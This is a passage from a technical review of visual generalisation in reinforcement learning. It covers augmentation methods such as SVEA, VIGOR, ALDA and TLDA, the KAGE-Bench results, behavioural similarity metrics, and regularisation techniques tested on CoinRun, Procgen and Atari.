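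In the hardest of three tasks used to test SVEA, a simulated robot arm had to push a cube to a red mark. DrQ succeeded 76% of the time in the training scene and 26% across 25 test scenes with different colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. With random convolution added, DrQ barely learned to push, and its success rates fell to 13% and 12%. SVEA learned the task with the same augmentation, succeeding 72% of the time in the training scene and 48% in the test scenes.

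### Agents that plan with a learned model

The methods described so far map a picture directly to an action or a value. A model-based agent also learns to predict what its actions will do. In TD-MPC2, one such algorithm, an encoder turns the picture into a latent state z, a list of numbers. A dynamics model predicts the next z from the current z and an action. The agent chooses what to do by using these predictions to try out sequences of actions.

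Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) argue in *VIGOR* that changes of appearance harm such an agent in two ways. An unfamiliar background distorts z, and the dynamics model then compounds the error, because it starts from the distorted z and feeds each prediction into the next. If the error grew by 30% per step, it would be almost four times as large after five steps. In their tests, TD-MPC2 had the lowest average return of nine methods on both benchmarks, although it is one of the fastest to learn.

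Their method, VIGOR, changes the training of the model in three ways:

- It splits each batch of training pictures into two halves. One half receives only a small random shift, and the other half receives a shift and then a strong alteration, normally an overlay.
- It starts the dynamics model from this mixture and runs it forward several steps. At each step h it penalises the squared distance ‖ẑ_{t+h} − z_{t+h}‖², where ẑ is the prediction and z is the encoding of the real later picture with only a small shift. A strongly altered start must therefore lead to the same predicted future as a clean one.
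- It adds a loss adapted from SODA, which keeps the encodings of the weakly and strongly altered versions of a picture close together.

Park and colleagues trained every agent on clean images and tested it under seven kinds of visual change, with ten random seeds. On six DMControl tasks, VIGOR's average return was 778, compared with 752 for the next best method, 726 for SVEA and 599 for TD-MPC2. On four simulated manipulation tasks from Robosuite, VIGOR averaged 132, compared with 92 for the next best method and 40 for TD-MPC2. The Robosuite lead shrinks from 44% to 16% under the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, so a minority of very good results accounts for much of the lead.

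Further experiments on two tasks from each benchmark support the diagnosis of compounding errors. Without the penalty on predictions, VIGOR kept 89% of its DMControl score but only 46% of its Robosuite score. Without the encoder loss, it kept 93% and 88%, respectively. Splitting the batch also helped. On DMControl, VIGOR kept 48% of its full score with strong alterations on every picture and 83% with small shifts alone. On Robosuite, it kept 62% with strong alterations and 47% with small shifts. An agent may never learn a good model if it sees only strong alterations, but training only on weak ones leaves it unprepared for severe changes.

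Park and colleagues also claim that consistent predictions, not the choice of alteration, make VIGOR robust. Three different strong alterations all gave good results on three DMControl tasks, which is some support. But overlays did better than random convolution, and all three tasks come from the easier benchmark. Applying the idea to a second model-based algorithm, DreamerV3, raised its average return from 635 to 768 on DMControl and from 64 to 98 on Robosuite. VIGOR still has trouble when the camera rotates, and Park and colleagues have not tested it with changed physics or on real robots.

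### Doing without augmentation

Batra and Sukhatme object to augmentation because of the amount of training data it needs. To teach a policy to ignore lighting, wall colour and camera noise, the training examples have to cover the ways in which all of these can vary, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. Their alternative, ALDA, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025, uses only the original training images.

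ALDA tries to give each independent feature of the scene its own number, so that one number might hold the angle of a robot's torso and another the colour of the floor. This is called disentanglement. The encoder produces 12 numbers for each picture, and each number has its own short list of values learned in training. ALDA replaces the encoder's output e_j for feature j with a weighted average of the values v_jk on that list,

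z_j = Σ_k w_jk · v_jk, where w_jk is proportional to exp(−β |e_j − v_jk|).

With a large β, nearly all the weight goes to the closest value on the list. If the floor colours in training corresponded to 0.2 and 0.4, and a new floor gives 0.9, ALDA passes 0.4 to the policy. The number for the torso doesn't change. The policy then acts as if the robot were in the same posture on a familiar floor.

On four DMControl tasks, ALDA outperformed every other method compared except SVEA, both with new colours and in a harder test with video backgrounds and a shaking camera. SVEA had trained with overlays from a large outside collection of photographs, but ALDA matched it on some tasks without using these overlays. SVEA sometimes did worse than ALDA when it trained with other alterations instead. Every method's performance fell severely in the shaking-camera test. *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in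 Robot Manipulation* (2025) extends ALDA to robots that learn by imitating demonstrations and reports similar gains.

Batra and Sukhatme also prove a result that links the two approaches. If a value function is unaffected by irrelevant features, no number in its encoding can mix relevant and irrelevant features, so the encoding must either keep the two kinds separate or leave out the irrelevant ones. Augmentation can lead to either outcome, while ALDA is designed to keep every feature. This matters if the task may later change, because a robot that switches from stacking blue cubes to stacking red ones needs colour information that it might have learned to discard.

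How well ALDA separates features is hard to judge, because the usual measures of disentanglement require the true list of features, which nobody has for these tasks. The evidence consists of pictures showing what changes when one number varies. The replacement step also treats all features alike. Replacement helps when the unfamiliar feature is a floor colour, but if the robot's torso were at an angle never reached in training, ALDA would pass on the nearest familiar angle, and the policy would act on the wrong posture.

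### One visual change at a time

Most of these benchmarks change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which changes reduce performance. KAGE-Bench, which Cherepanov and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, has 34 pairs of versions of the platform game described earlier. Each pair has one version for training and one for testing, which differ in a single visual setting.

Cherepanov and colleagues trained a standard PPO agent on the first version of each pair, with ten random seeds and 25 million steps per run. The agent saw one picture at a time. An attempt succeeded if the character travelled at least 490 units within 500 steps.

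| What changed | Pairs | Success, training → test | Distance, training → test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character's appearance | 5 | 0.76 → 0.60 | 397 → 387 |
| Moving distractors | 6 | 0.81 → 0.56 | 414 → 397 |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 → 0.42 | 463 → 323 |
| Colour of the platforms | 1 | 0.86 → 0.32 | 452 → 434 |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 → 0.16 | 426 → 338 |
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 9 | 0.83 → 0.11 | 431 → 381 |

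Under image filters the character still covered 88% of its usual distance, but it almost never finished in time. Measuring only distance would have missed most of this failure. An agent that ignored the picture and always pressed right and jump would succeed 59% of the time, which is more often than the trained agents did in every row except the first. The game penalises constant jumping heavily, so this policy would score badly. Even so, the comparison suggests that the unfamiliar pictures led the agents to act wrongly, as well as depriving them of information.

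The averages hide large differences between pairs. For agents trained on a black background, the success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.01 on visual noise. Wandering characters in the background made no difference, but seven moving shapes that looked just like the agent's character cut the success rate from 0.75 to 0.06. These shapes may be more than a distraction, since a single picture might not show which shape the agent controls.

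Agents generalised much better when their training backgrounds were more varied. Agents trained on a black background succeeded 1% of the time when the background was purple, lime or indigo. Those trained on red, green and blue succeeded 65% of the time on the same test colours, compared with 80% in training. Training on three photographs removed the gap to a new photograph, with success of 0.77 in training and 0.78 in the test. This was a small improvement, because training on one photograph already left a gap of only about 10%. A detailed photograph may contain enough variety to stop a policy from relying on a plain background.

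Cherepanov and colleagues tried augmentation on eight of the hardest pairs. PPO with colour-cutout, applied in the simple RAD manner, learned the training version perfectly in every case. The augmentation improved test success on seven of the eight pairs, but large gaps between training and test remained. Success rose from 0.06 to 0.34 with the seven lookalike shapes, from 0.04 to 0.23 with four added lights, and only from 0.01 to 0.03 when a filter shifted every hue by 180 degrees. On the eighth pair, where the platforms changed from cyan to red, success fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Colour-cutout hides patches of the picture but leaves the rest of the platform cyan, which may explain why it didn't help there, but not why it made things worse.

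These numbers come from one simple game with stylised changes, so they are not a general ranking of visual difficulty. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a trial with the same kind of PPO agent, and different changes might be hard for another agent. They also recorded each run's best value at any point in training, separately for the training and test versions. The success rates are therefore optimistic, because someone who deploys a policy has no test scores to help them pick the best point in training.

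Four other methods succeeded only about 1% of the time even in the training version of the game: PPO with random cropping and resizing, DrQ, SVEA and CURL, which trains the encoder to match different crops of the same picture. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that cropping and shifting destroyed information about position on the screen, which the agent needs to judge its distance from a cliff and time its jumps. The two versions of PPO support this explanation, because they differed mainly in the alteration and only the one with cropping failed. The other three methods are weaker evidence because they use different learning algorithms and ran on separate code. A plain shift also moves the character and the cliff together, which usually preserves the distance between them.

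## Augmentations that hide what the task needs

Recolouring a picture can hide information that a policy needs, just as cropping may have done in KAGE-Bench. A robot that picks ripe tomatoes and leaves green ones needs to see their colour to know which behaviour is right. If its training program recolours the pictures but keeps the original targets, the robot learns to treat ripe and unripe fruit alike. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that augmentations which do not suit a task can interfere with learning critical features.

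### Gold coins and silver coins

Suppose an agent meets one coin per episode. A fraction p of the coins are gold and the rest are silver. The agent earns 1 for collecting a gold coin, −1 for collecting a silver coin and 0 for leaving a coin. A policy that uses colour collects only the gold coins, so its average return is p.

Now suppose training makes the policy fully invariant to recolouring, so that π(a | o) = π(a | f(o, ν)) for every picture o and every random setting ν. If one of those settings turns the picture of a gold coin into the picture of a silver one, the policy must give both pictures the same action probabilities. Write q for the probability that it collects a coin. Its average return is

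p·q − (1 − p)·q = (2p − 1)·q.

The best q is 1 if most coins are gold and 0 if most are silver, so the loss compared with the policy that uses colour is

p − max(0, 2p − 1) = min(p, 1 − p).

When half the coins are gold, the invariant policy loses the entire return of 0.5. When 90% are gold, it collects every coin and earns 0.8 instead of 0.9. That loss would be easy to miss on a training curve, even though the policy wrongly collects every silver coin. If the penalty for a silver coin were 20, still with 90% gold, the best invariant policy would leave every coin and lose the whole 0.9.

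A penalty such as DrAC's discourages a policy from responding differently to a picture and its altered version, but doesn't forbid it. Suppose half the coins are gold, every altered picture swaps the two colours, and training maximises the return minus α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two responses. With α = 0.1, the best policy collects 87% of gold coins and 13% of silver ones, for a return of 0.37. With α = 1, the best policy collects 56% and 44%, for a return of 0.06. Raileanu and colleagues tried values of α from 0.0001 to 1 in DrAC and chose 0.1. DrAC's training objective is not the return itself, so these percentages don't apply to it, but a stronger penalty still makes a useful cue harder to use.

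### When the policy can still find the cue

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) introduced the random convolution described earlier in *Network Randomization*. They trained an image classifier on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. An ordinary network got 40% of the test pictures right, which is worse than guessing, because it had learned to classify by brightness. With random convolution, the network got 84% right.

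The same treatment would harm an agent that had to decide by brightness. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method would fail if an agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones that differed only in colour, but say it can still work when something else distinguishes the objects. They tested this on a version of CoinRun in which the agent had to collect a gold coin and avoid a silver one. Their agent learned the task and did much better than ordinary PPO when the background changed.

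However, the layout of the level never changed, and Lee and colleagues attribute the agent's success to its use of location. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can succeed without colour when location gives the same information. If the two coins swapped places in the test, an agent that relied on location would presumably go to the silver one.

Some tasks depend on whether colours match. In one puzzle, an agent has to open doors with keys of the same colour. Random convolution applies one filter to the whole picture, so a blue key and a blue door may both turn orange, but they still match. The policy needs only that match to solve the puzzle, so it can do without the original colours.

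Lee and colleagues also suggest raising the share of unaltered pictures in training for difficult cases. To see why this could help in the coin example, suppose half the coins are gold, and recolouring makes each coin look gold or silver at random, regardless of its true colour. Among pictures that look gold, the coins in unaltered ones are always worth 1, while those in recoloured ones are worth 0 on average. If a share α of all pictures is unaltered, the network's best estimate is +α for a coin that looks gold and −α for one that looks silver. The sign is right for any α above 0, but when α is small, other errors can easily hide the difference. Lee and colleagues normally used a share of 10%, which gave the best results on unseen CoinRun themes. Colour was decoration there, so 10% may be too low for a game in which colour matters.

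### A jump that depends on the obstacle

The jumping task is a simple game for testing whether agents learn the right cue. In Google Research's *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning using Policy Similarity Embeddings*, the agent is a white block that learns from pixels and moves towards a grey obstacle. It has to jump at a specific distance from the obstacle or it will eventually hit the obstacle. The obstacle's position and the floor's height differ between layouts. An agent can succeed in training by memorising where on the screen to jump in each layout, but the right place to jump changes when the obstacle moves. Agents trained on only a few layouts struggle when the obstacle is somewhere new.

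Agarwal, Machado and colleagues used this game in 2021 to test a method called policy similarity embeddings. They trained agents on 18 of 286 layouts and tested them on the rest. When the training layouts were spread widely over the range, agents trained with two standard forms of regularisation (dropout and a penalty on large network weights) solved fewer than a fifth of the new layouts. Agents trained with random convolution solved about half. Those trained with policy similarity embeddings solved about a third, and nearly nine in ten when random convolution was added. The combination probably did so well because the two methods help in different ways. Random convolution makes the policy less sensitive to colour and texture, but it never moves the obstacle, so it doesn't directly teach the policy about distance.

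They then made the obstacle's colour matter by requiring the agent to jump over red obstacles but run into green ones. The agent trained on both colours, so it could learn what each meant. Every method did well on green obstacles, since running into one requires no timing. On new layouts with red obstacles, random convolution did worse than dropout and the weight penalty, although it had done much better than both in the original game. Policy similarity embeddings did best, and adding random convolution to them lowered the score.

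### States that call for the same behaviour

Policy similarity embeddings rely on a measure of distance between states, the policy similarity metric. Two states are close if the best actions agree now and continue to agree in the states that follow. For states x and y, which may come from different layouts, the distance is

d(x, y) = D(π*(· | x), π*(· | y)) + γ · W_d(P*(· | x), P*(· | y)).

Here π* is the best policy for each state's own layout, and D measures how much its action probabilities differ between x and y. P* gives the probabilities of the next state when the agent follows π*. W_d is the Wasserstein distance, which pairs up the possible next states as closely as it can and takes the average distance d within the pairs. If each action has only one outcome, this is simply the distance between the two next states, so the formula becomes

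d(x, y) = D(x, y) + γ · d(x′, y′).

Suppose γ = 0.9, and D is 0 when the best actions agree and 1 when they differ. If the agent in each of two layouts should move right for three steps, jump, and then keep moving right, the distance between the starting states is 0, even if the obstacles are in different parts of the screen. If the agent in the second layout should instead move right for five steps before jumping, the best actions differ at steps 3 and 5, counting from 0, and the distance is 0.9³ + 0.9⁵, or about 1.32. If the second obstacle is green and the agent there should never jump, the best actions differ only at step 3, and the distance between the starting states is 0.9³, or about 0.73. Between the states reached at step 3, the distance is 1, because the agent should jump in one layout but not in the other.

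Training uses these distances in a form of contrastive learning. The encoder learns to give similar vectors to states from different layouts that are close under the metric, and dissimilar vectors to states that are far apart. The policy becomes less sensitive to differences that do not affect the best actions, and nobody has to decide in advance whether colour is one of them.

A major drawback of this method is that computing the metric requires a good policy for every training layout. These policies are easy to get in the jumping task, where the right moment to jump is known, but much harder to get for a robot that has no good controller yet. Errors in the policies also make the distances less accurate. If passing an obstacle on the left or the right is equally good, the policy for one layout may go left and the policy for another may go right. The metric would then separate states that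 one behaviour could have handled.

Agarwal et al. (2021) build on the same idea in *Behavior Predictive Representations for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, but without comparing pairs of states. They train the agent to predict its own encodings several steps ahead, so that the best action at each of those steps can be worked out from the predicted encodings. They report large gains on the jumping task.

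### Comparing rewards instead of actions

Bisimulation is an older way to decide which states are alike. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. A bisimulation metric turns this yes-or-no test into a distance. Many recent methods use a version that follows only the current policy. In the notation of Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, it has the form

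d(x, y) = c_R · (difference in reward) + c_T · (distance between next states),

where c_R and c_T are weights. The structure matches the policy similarity metric, except that rewards take the place of actions.

This difference matters in the earlier pushing example, where a red lamp marks reversed controls and the best policy receives no penalty under either lamp colour. A bisimulation metric that follows the best policy therefore assigns distance 0 to the two starting states, although they require opposite actions. Full bisimulation distinguishes them because it compares every action, and a push of −1 gives a penalty of 0 in one state and 4 in the other.

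| Two states that differ only in | Full bisimulation | Bisimulation under the best policy | Policy similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour of an irrelevant background | Same | Same | Same |
| A lamp that shows whether the controls are reversed | Different | Same | Different |
| The size of all rewards, which are doubled in one | Different | Different | Same |

The last row shows that bisimulation can also be too strict. Doubling every reward leaves the best actions unchanged, so a policy doesn't need to distinguish the states, but they are still not bisimilar because their rewards differ.

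It is less clear in practice than in theory that learned metrics of this kind help. Luo and colleagues tested five methods based on reward and dynamics in 370 configurations of simulated control tasks with various kinds of irrelevant noise. They measured both the return and how well each encoder filtered out the noise. The metric loss brought only a marginal benefit when it was the only loss used to train the encoder. Much of the success of the strongest method on tasks without images came from two other components, a loss for predicting the next encoding and a step that rescales the encoder's output.

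Their tests did not include the policy similarity metric, so they don't contradict its results on the jumping task. The distractions were also designed to be irrelevant, so the study cannot show whether a learned metric would keep colour information that the task needs. It does show that a method's overall score can be poor evidence that its learned metric works.

### Choosing an augmentation by training return

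Another option is to keep ordinary augmentation but choose the alteration to suit the task. Raileanu and colleagues did this with UCB-DrAC, which chooses among eight alterations while the agent trains. UCB stands for upper confidence bound, a standard rule for choosing among options of unknown value. Before update t, the program picks the alteration f with the highest value of

Q_t(f) + c · √(log t / N_t(f)).

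N_t(f) is the number of times the program has picked f so far. Q_t(f) is the average return in the training levels after the last ten updates that used f. Only recent returns count because the agent keeps improving. The second term is larger for alterations that the program has seldom tried. With c = 0.1, the value Raileanu and colleagues used, an alteration tried 4 times in 100 updates gets a bonus of 0.11, compared with 0.03 for one tried 50 times.

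The best alteration varied from game to game and was hard to predict. Cropping was best in about half of the Procgen games. Colour jitter was best in *Ninja* and random convolution in *Jumper*, although those two games look similar. With PPO's average test score set to 100, UCB-DrAC scored 140, about the same as DrAC with the best alteration for each game. Choosing an alteration at random before every update scored only 103. In *Ninja*, UCB-DrAC took 15 million of the 25 million training steps to settle on an alteration, because the alterations had similar effects early on.

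This rule offers some protection if the agent needs the cue during training. When half the coins are gold and half silver, recolouring can reduce the agent's return to zero, so the program should learn to avoid it. The protection weakens as the cue becomes rarer. With 99% gold coins, ignoring colour lowers the return by at most 0.01, which ordinary variation in the returns could hide. If training contains no silver coins, ignoring colour doesn't lower the return at all. Recolouring may even look like the best choice if it helps the agent learn faster, and the agent would then collect the first silver coin it met. Raileanu and colleagues did not test such a case, but this outcome follows from choosing augmentations by training return alone.

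### Sparing the pixels that the policy uses

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Touch What Matters*, choose which parts of each picture to alter. Their method, task-aware Lipschitz data augmentation, or TLDA, starts by testing how sensitive the policy is to each pixel. It disturbs a small area around pixel (i, j) and computes

K_ij = (change in the action probabilities) / (change in the picture).

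TLDA is named after the Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. It leaves a pixel alone if the pixel's constant, K_ij, is at least the average for the picture, and strongly alters all the others. Suppose disturbing a coin changes the probability of collecting it from 0.95 to 0.15, while an equally large disturbance to the sky changes that probability by 0.01. TLDA would then keep the coin's original colour and change the sky's.

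Yuan and colleagues report that TLDA had the best score in 7 of 10 DMControl tests with new colours or video backgrounds. Keeping random patches of the original picture, instead of the pixels TLDA selects, made learning worse in some tasks, so it matters which pixels the method leaves unaltered. Their theory adds little support. They prove a bound on how much an alteration can change the estimated return, but even for a policy completely insensitive to the alteration, the bound is 2r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible size of a reward, and no two returns can differ by more than that.

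TLDA's weakness is that it measures what the current policy uses, which may not be what the task needs. If every coin in training was gold, a policy that collects them all may be barely sensitive to their colour. TLDA could then recolour the coins and train the policy to ignore colour even more firmly. Early in training, it could do the same with a cue that the policy has yet to learn. It could also preserve a cue that the task doesn't need. Song and colleagues' *Sonic* agents relied on the scoreboard, so TLDA would probably have left it unchanged, although augmentation ought to disrupt it.

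More varied augmentation does not solve this problem. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) combines several alterations to make the training images more diverse. This should help the policy cope with a wider range of irrelevant changes, but each added alteration could also remove information the task needs.

### Knowledge from outside the training data

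When training gives no sign that a cue matters, people who know the task can supply that information. *Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning* (2026) uses this approach for farm robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. An image-segmentation model marks the task-relevant region in the first frame of a demonstration, and a second model tracks it through the rest. The training program heavily randomises everything outside the region. Inside it, the program uses domain knowledge to make only changes that suit the task. For a tomato picker, that could mean varying the shadows on the fruit while leaving its ripeness visible, even if every tomato in the demonstrations was ripe. The method can protect only the cues that people identify in advance.

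Sometimes the designer also knows how an alteration changes the right action. *Multi-Group Equivariant Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning in Robot Manipulation* (2025) uses such knowledge to alter the whole training example, including the action and the reward, and stores the result alongside the original. In a symmetrical game, a program could mirror the picture and swap left and right in the stored action. The policy would then learn to respond to the mirrored scene with the mirrored action, a property called equivariance. Similarly, a program that turns a gold coin silver could also change the reward for collecting it from 1 to −1. This would teach the agent to avoid silver coins without ever meeting one, but the programmer would need to know in advance that silver coins carry a penalty.

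## Regularisation and simpler policies

Regularisation adds a penalty or constraint that favours, among the policies that fit the training contexts, one whose output depends less on its input. Data augmentation also regularises a policy, but it specifies which changes the policy should ignore. Keeping a tomato's colour unchanged during augmentation, for example, requires knowing that ripeness matters. A general penalty needs no such knowledge, but it can therefore remove a needed cue as easily as a misleading one.

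### How the standard techniques work

Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, adds (λ/2)·‖θ‖² to the training loss L, where θ is the list of the network's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a step size of α, each update becomes

θ ← (1 − αλ)θ − α∇L,

so every weight shrinks a little unless the loss keeps pushing it back. To see why this can help, take a network that should output 1 in each of N training levels. A weight w acts on a feature that all the levels share, such as a pit in front of the character. Each level also has its own background, with a separate weight v that acts only in that level. Any split with w + v = 1 fits the training levels perfectly. The penalty is proportional to w² + N·v², which is lowest when

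w = N/(N + 1) and v = 1/(N + 1).

When trained on one level, the network relies equally on the pit and the background. When trained on 200 levels, it gets 99.5% of its output from the pit, because memorising takes one weight per level and the general rule takes only one in total.

Weight decay offers much less protection against a misleading cue that every level shares, such as the timer in *Sonic*. If two cues always agree in training, weight decay splits the output between them and gives more of it to the cue with the larger magnitude. A cue with three times the magnitude of the other supplies 90% of the output, even if it is the misleading one.

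Dropout sets each of a layer's outputs to zero with a fixed probability during training. Because any output might be set to zero, the network learns to depend on many units rather than a few, which makes memorising harder. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and variance in the current batch of training examples. The same picture therefore produces slightly different outputs in different batches, and this noise regularises the network. Layer normalisation avoids this noise by computing the mean and variance from the layer's outputs for a single input. Weight normalisation separates the length of a weight vector from its direction.

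An entropy bonus rewards the policy for acting randomly. Its main purpose is to keep the agent exploring, but it also discourages overconfident responses. In a single decision with a bonus of weight k, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/k), where Q is the action's expected return. With k = 0.01, this policy picks the better of two actions 73% of the time if their returns differ by 0.01, and 99% of the time if they differ by 0.05. Early stopping ends training before the policy has fully adapted to the training contexts. Choosing when to stop without biasing the test results requires a third set of contexts, separate from the training and test sets.

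Practitioners also have to choose how strong to make each technique. *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives* (2025) notes that the training data do not determine choices such as the strength of weight decay, and that results in reinforcement learning can be highly sensitive to them.

### CoinRun, one technique at a time

Few researchers regularised reinforcement learning agents before 2018, presumably because the usual benchmarks showed no gap between training and test performance. Cobbe and colleagues tried the standard regularisation techniques on CoinRun, with a fixed set of 500 training levels. Without regularisation, the same network scored 99.2 out of 100 on its training levels and 80.3 on new ones.

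| Technique | What they varied | Effect on generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Strength, up to 0.00025 | Noticeably smaller gap; 0.0001 worked best |
| Dropout | Probability, up to 0.25 | Smaller gap, but less effective than weight decay; 0.1 worked best |
| Batch normalisation | Added after every convolutional layer | Significantly better test score |
| Augmentation | Randomly coloured rectangles | Better test score |
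| Random actions | How often a random action replaced the agent's choice | Larger improvement than any technique above |
| Entropy bonus | Strength, starting from the usual 0.01 | About as large as for random actions |

The lead of the last two techniques is hard to interpret because those agents trained for 512 million steps, while the agents with weight decay trained for only 256 million. The techniques could still plausibly explain the lead, because random actions push the agent off its practised route, so it has to learn what to do in more of each level.

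Cobbe and colleagues found that combining weight decay, augmentation and batch normalisation gave only slightly better test scores than the best of them alone, and suggest that these techniques may address similar underlying causes. They had little success combining random actions or high entropy bonuses with the other techniques, and could not explain why. *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization* (2019) found that batch normalisation changed the size of a CoinRun network's weights while random actions did not, so the techniques do not all work the same way.

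The best regularisation technique also depends on the task. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compared three techniques in two small grid games, using its own measure of the gap between training and deployment. Weight decay reduced the gap in both games. Layer normalisation worked better in one game and weight normalisation in the other.

### When noise spoils the training data

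An agent's training examples depend on what its policy does, whereas an image classifier learns from a fixed set. Noise in the policy therefore also affects the data. For example, if dropout disables the wrong units when a game character is at the edge of a pit, the character may fall in before the agent sees the rest of the level.

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (Igl, Ciosek and colleagues, 2019) identifies two further problems. If dropout disables different units for the new and old policies, PPO's ratio changes even when the weights have not, much as it does when RAD alters only one of the two pictures. Noise in the value estimates also makes the updates more erratic. The proposed remedy, selective noise injection, switches the noise off when the agent acts and when it estimates values, and mixes a noisy calculation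 with a noise-free one in the policy update.

They tested this on CoinRun with 500 training levels and new levels of the highest difficulty. Every agent used weight decay and augmentation. Adding batch normalisation or dropout lowered the test score. Batch normalisation lowered it most, although Cobbe and colleagues' best agent had combined it with weight decay and augmentation. Selective noise injection made dropout less harmful but still not useful. Each result comes from only three runs, but together with the earlier experiments they give little reason to combine these techniques.

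### Limiting the information a policy receives

The information bottleneck penalises dependence on the observation more directly. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(S; Z) = H(S) − H(S | Z).

H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. S is the observation, and Z is the encoding from which the policy chooses its action. In a variational information bottleneck, the encoder adds noise to Z, and training charges a penalty of

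β · KL[p(z | s) ‖ q(z)],

where q is a fixed bell-shaped distribution. An encoder that produces q for every picture pays nothing, but then the policy can't tell any pictures apart. To distinguish a pit from solid ground, the encoder has to move their encodings away from q, and that costs something. On average, the KL term is at least as large as the mutual information, so keeping it small limits how much the policy can learn from the picture.

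Igl and colleagues combined this penalty with selective noise injection and beat their CoinRun baseline. In a grid world with a new random layout in every episode, their agent reached the goal in 43% of two-room layouts and 21% of three-room layouts. The other agents solved fewer than 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room layouts. The advantage did not extend to Procgen as a whole. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) later compared methods on all 16 games in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* and reported a test score of 103 for this method and 100 for PPO.

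A bottleneck can also help when the physics changes. *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) raised β gradually during training, so that the policy could adjust to receiving less information. A pole-balancing policy trained this way still worked when physical parameters were more than ten times larger than those in training. One behaviour can suit many poles, so this result does not show that a bottleneck helps when contexts require opposite actions.

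The same idea applies to people who demonstrate a task for a robot. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) hides part of the task information from the demonstrator, who must then explore instead of going straight to the solution. Its theory links how well the robot generalises with the mutual information between the task and the demonstrator's internal representation of it.

### Hiding progress from the policy

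Raileanu and Fergus trace some overfitting to the value function. Two levels of Procgen's *Ninja* begin with essentially the same scene on different backgrounds, and the agent should move right in both. A standard agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. The reward for finishing is 10, so with a discount factor of 0.999 the opening pictures have values of 9.76 and 9.51. Only irrelevant details such as the background distinguish the two pictures, so a network that predicts both values accurately must have memorised those details. Many agents use one network for both values and actions, so the policy can depend on the same details.

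A policy with its own network still does not train well on rewards alone, because they are too sparse and noisy. In their method, DAAC, Raileanu and Fergus therefore also train the policy network to predict the advantage of each action. The advantage is a relative measure, so it should vary less with the length of the level than the value does.

IDAAC adds an adversary, a second network called a discriminator. It receives the encodings of two observations from the same episode and estimates the probability D that the first came earlier. Training adjusts the policy's encoder to reduce

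−½ log D − ½ log(1 − D),

which is lowest at D = ½, when the discriminator can only guess. The encoding then reveals little about how far the episode has progressed.

On Procgen's test levels, with scores scaled so that PPO gets 100, DAAC scored 162.3 and IDAAC 163.7, compared with 139.7 for UCB-DrAC. IDAAC's adversary added only 1.4 points, well below the standard deviation of about 6 between runs, so almost all of the improvement came from the separate networks and the advantage predictions. In tests on four games, DAAC did worse when the policy network predicted values instead of advantages, or when one network did the work of both.

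Raileanu and Fergus also found that PPO agents trained on more levels predicted values less accurately but played new levels better. This fits their explanation, but it is weak evidence because adding levels could cause both changes. They acknowledge that hiding progress will not help in every task. For example, a robot that must return to its charger needs its battery gauge, but the adversary would train the encoder to discard the gauge reading because its fall shows which of two observations came first.

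### Atari games with changed rules

CoinRun's physics and goal are the same in every level. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) tested regularisation on changes that also affect how a game works. They used Atari games with built-in modes that alter the speed of objects, the penalties for mistakes or what the player can see. They trained DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, for 50 million frames in a game's default mode and then tested it in other modes. The regularised agents used both dropout and weight decay. The last column gives the score of an unregularised agent trained for 50 million frames in the changed mode itself.

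| Game and change | Not regularised | Regularised | Trained in the changed mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*: more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| *Freeway*: the same, and a collision sends the player back to the start | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| *Freeway*: cars speed up and slow down | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 |
| *Hero*: starts at a harder level | 82 | 117 | 1,425 |
| *Hero*: starts at a still harder level | 34 | 30 | 326 |
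| *Breakout*: bricks are invisible until hit | 43 | 31 | 68 |
| *Space Invaders*: shields move | 259 | 456 | 754 |
| *Space Invaders*: shields move and the ship is wider | 140 | 146 | 699 |
| *Space Invaders*: aliens are invisible until hit | 179 | 290 | 518 |

Regularisation raised the average score in seven of the nine tests, but some of these gains are doubtful. In the last *Space Invaders* test, the standard deviation across five runs was 258, more than twice the improvement. The settings for dropout and weight decay came from a search on *Freeway*, which may have inflated the *Freeway* results. An agent that repeated the best single action would score 5.0 and 4.2 in the first two *Freeway* tests, almost as much as the regularised agents. In six of the nine tests, the regularised agent did far worse than an agent trained in the changed mode.

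In *Freeway*, as unregularised training continued in the default mode, scores in the two modes with heavier traffic first rose and then fell. With regularisation, they kept rising for most of training. Early stopping at the peak would have helped the unregularised agent, but choosing when to stop would have required testing it in the new mode.

Farebrother and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of regularisation may be a better starting point for further training. After another 50 million frames of training in the changed mode of *Breakout*, the regularised agent scored 96 and the unregularised one 69. This helps anyone who can retrain a policy, but it is not zero-shot generalisation.

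### Copying a trained policy into fresh networks

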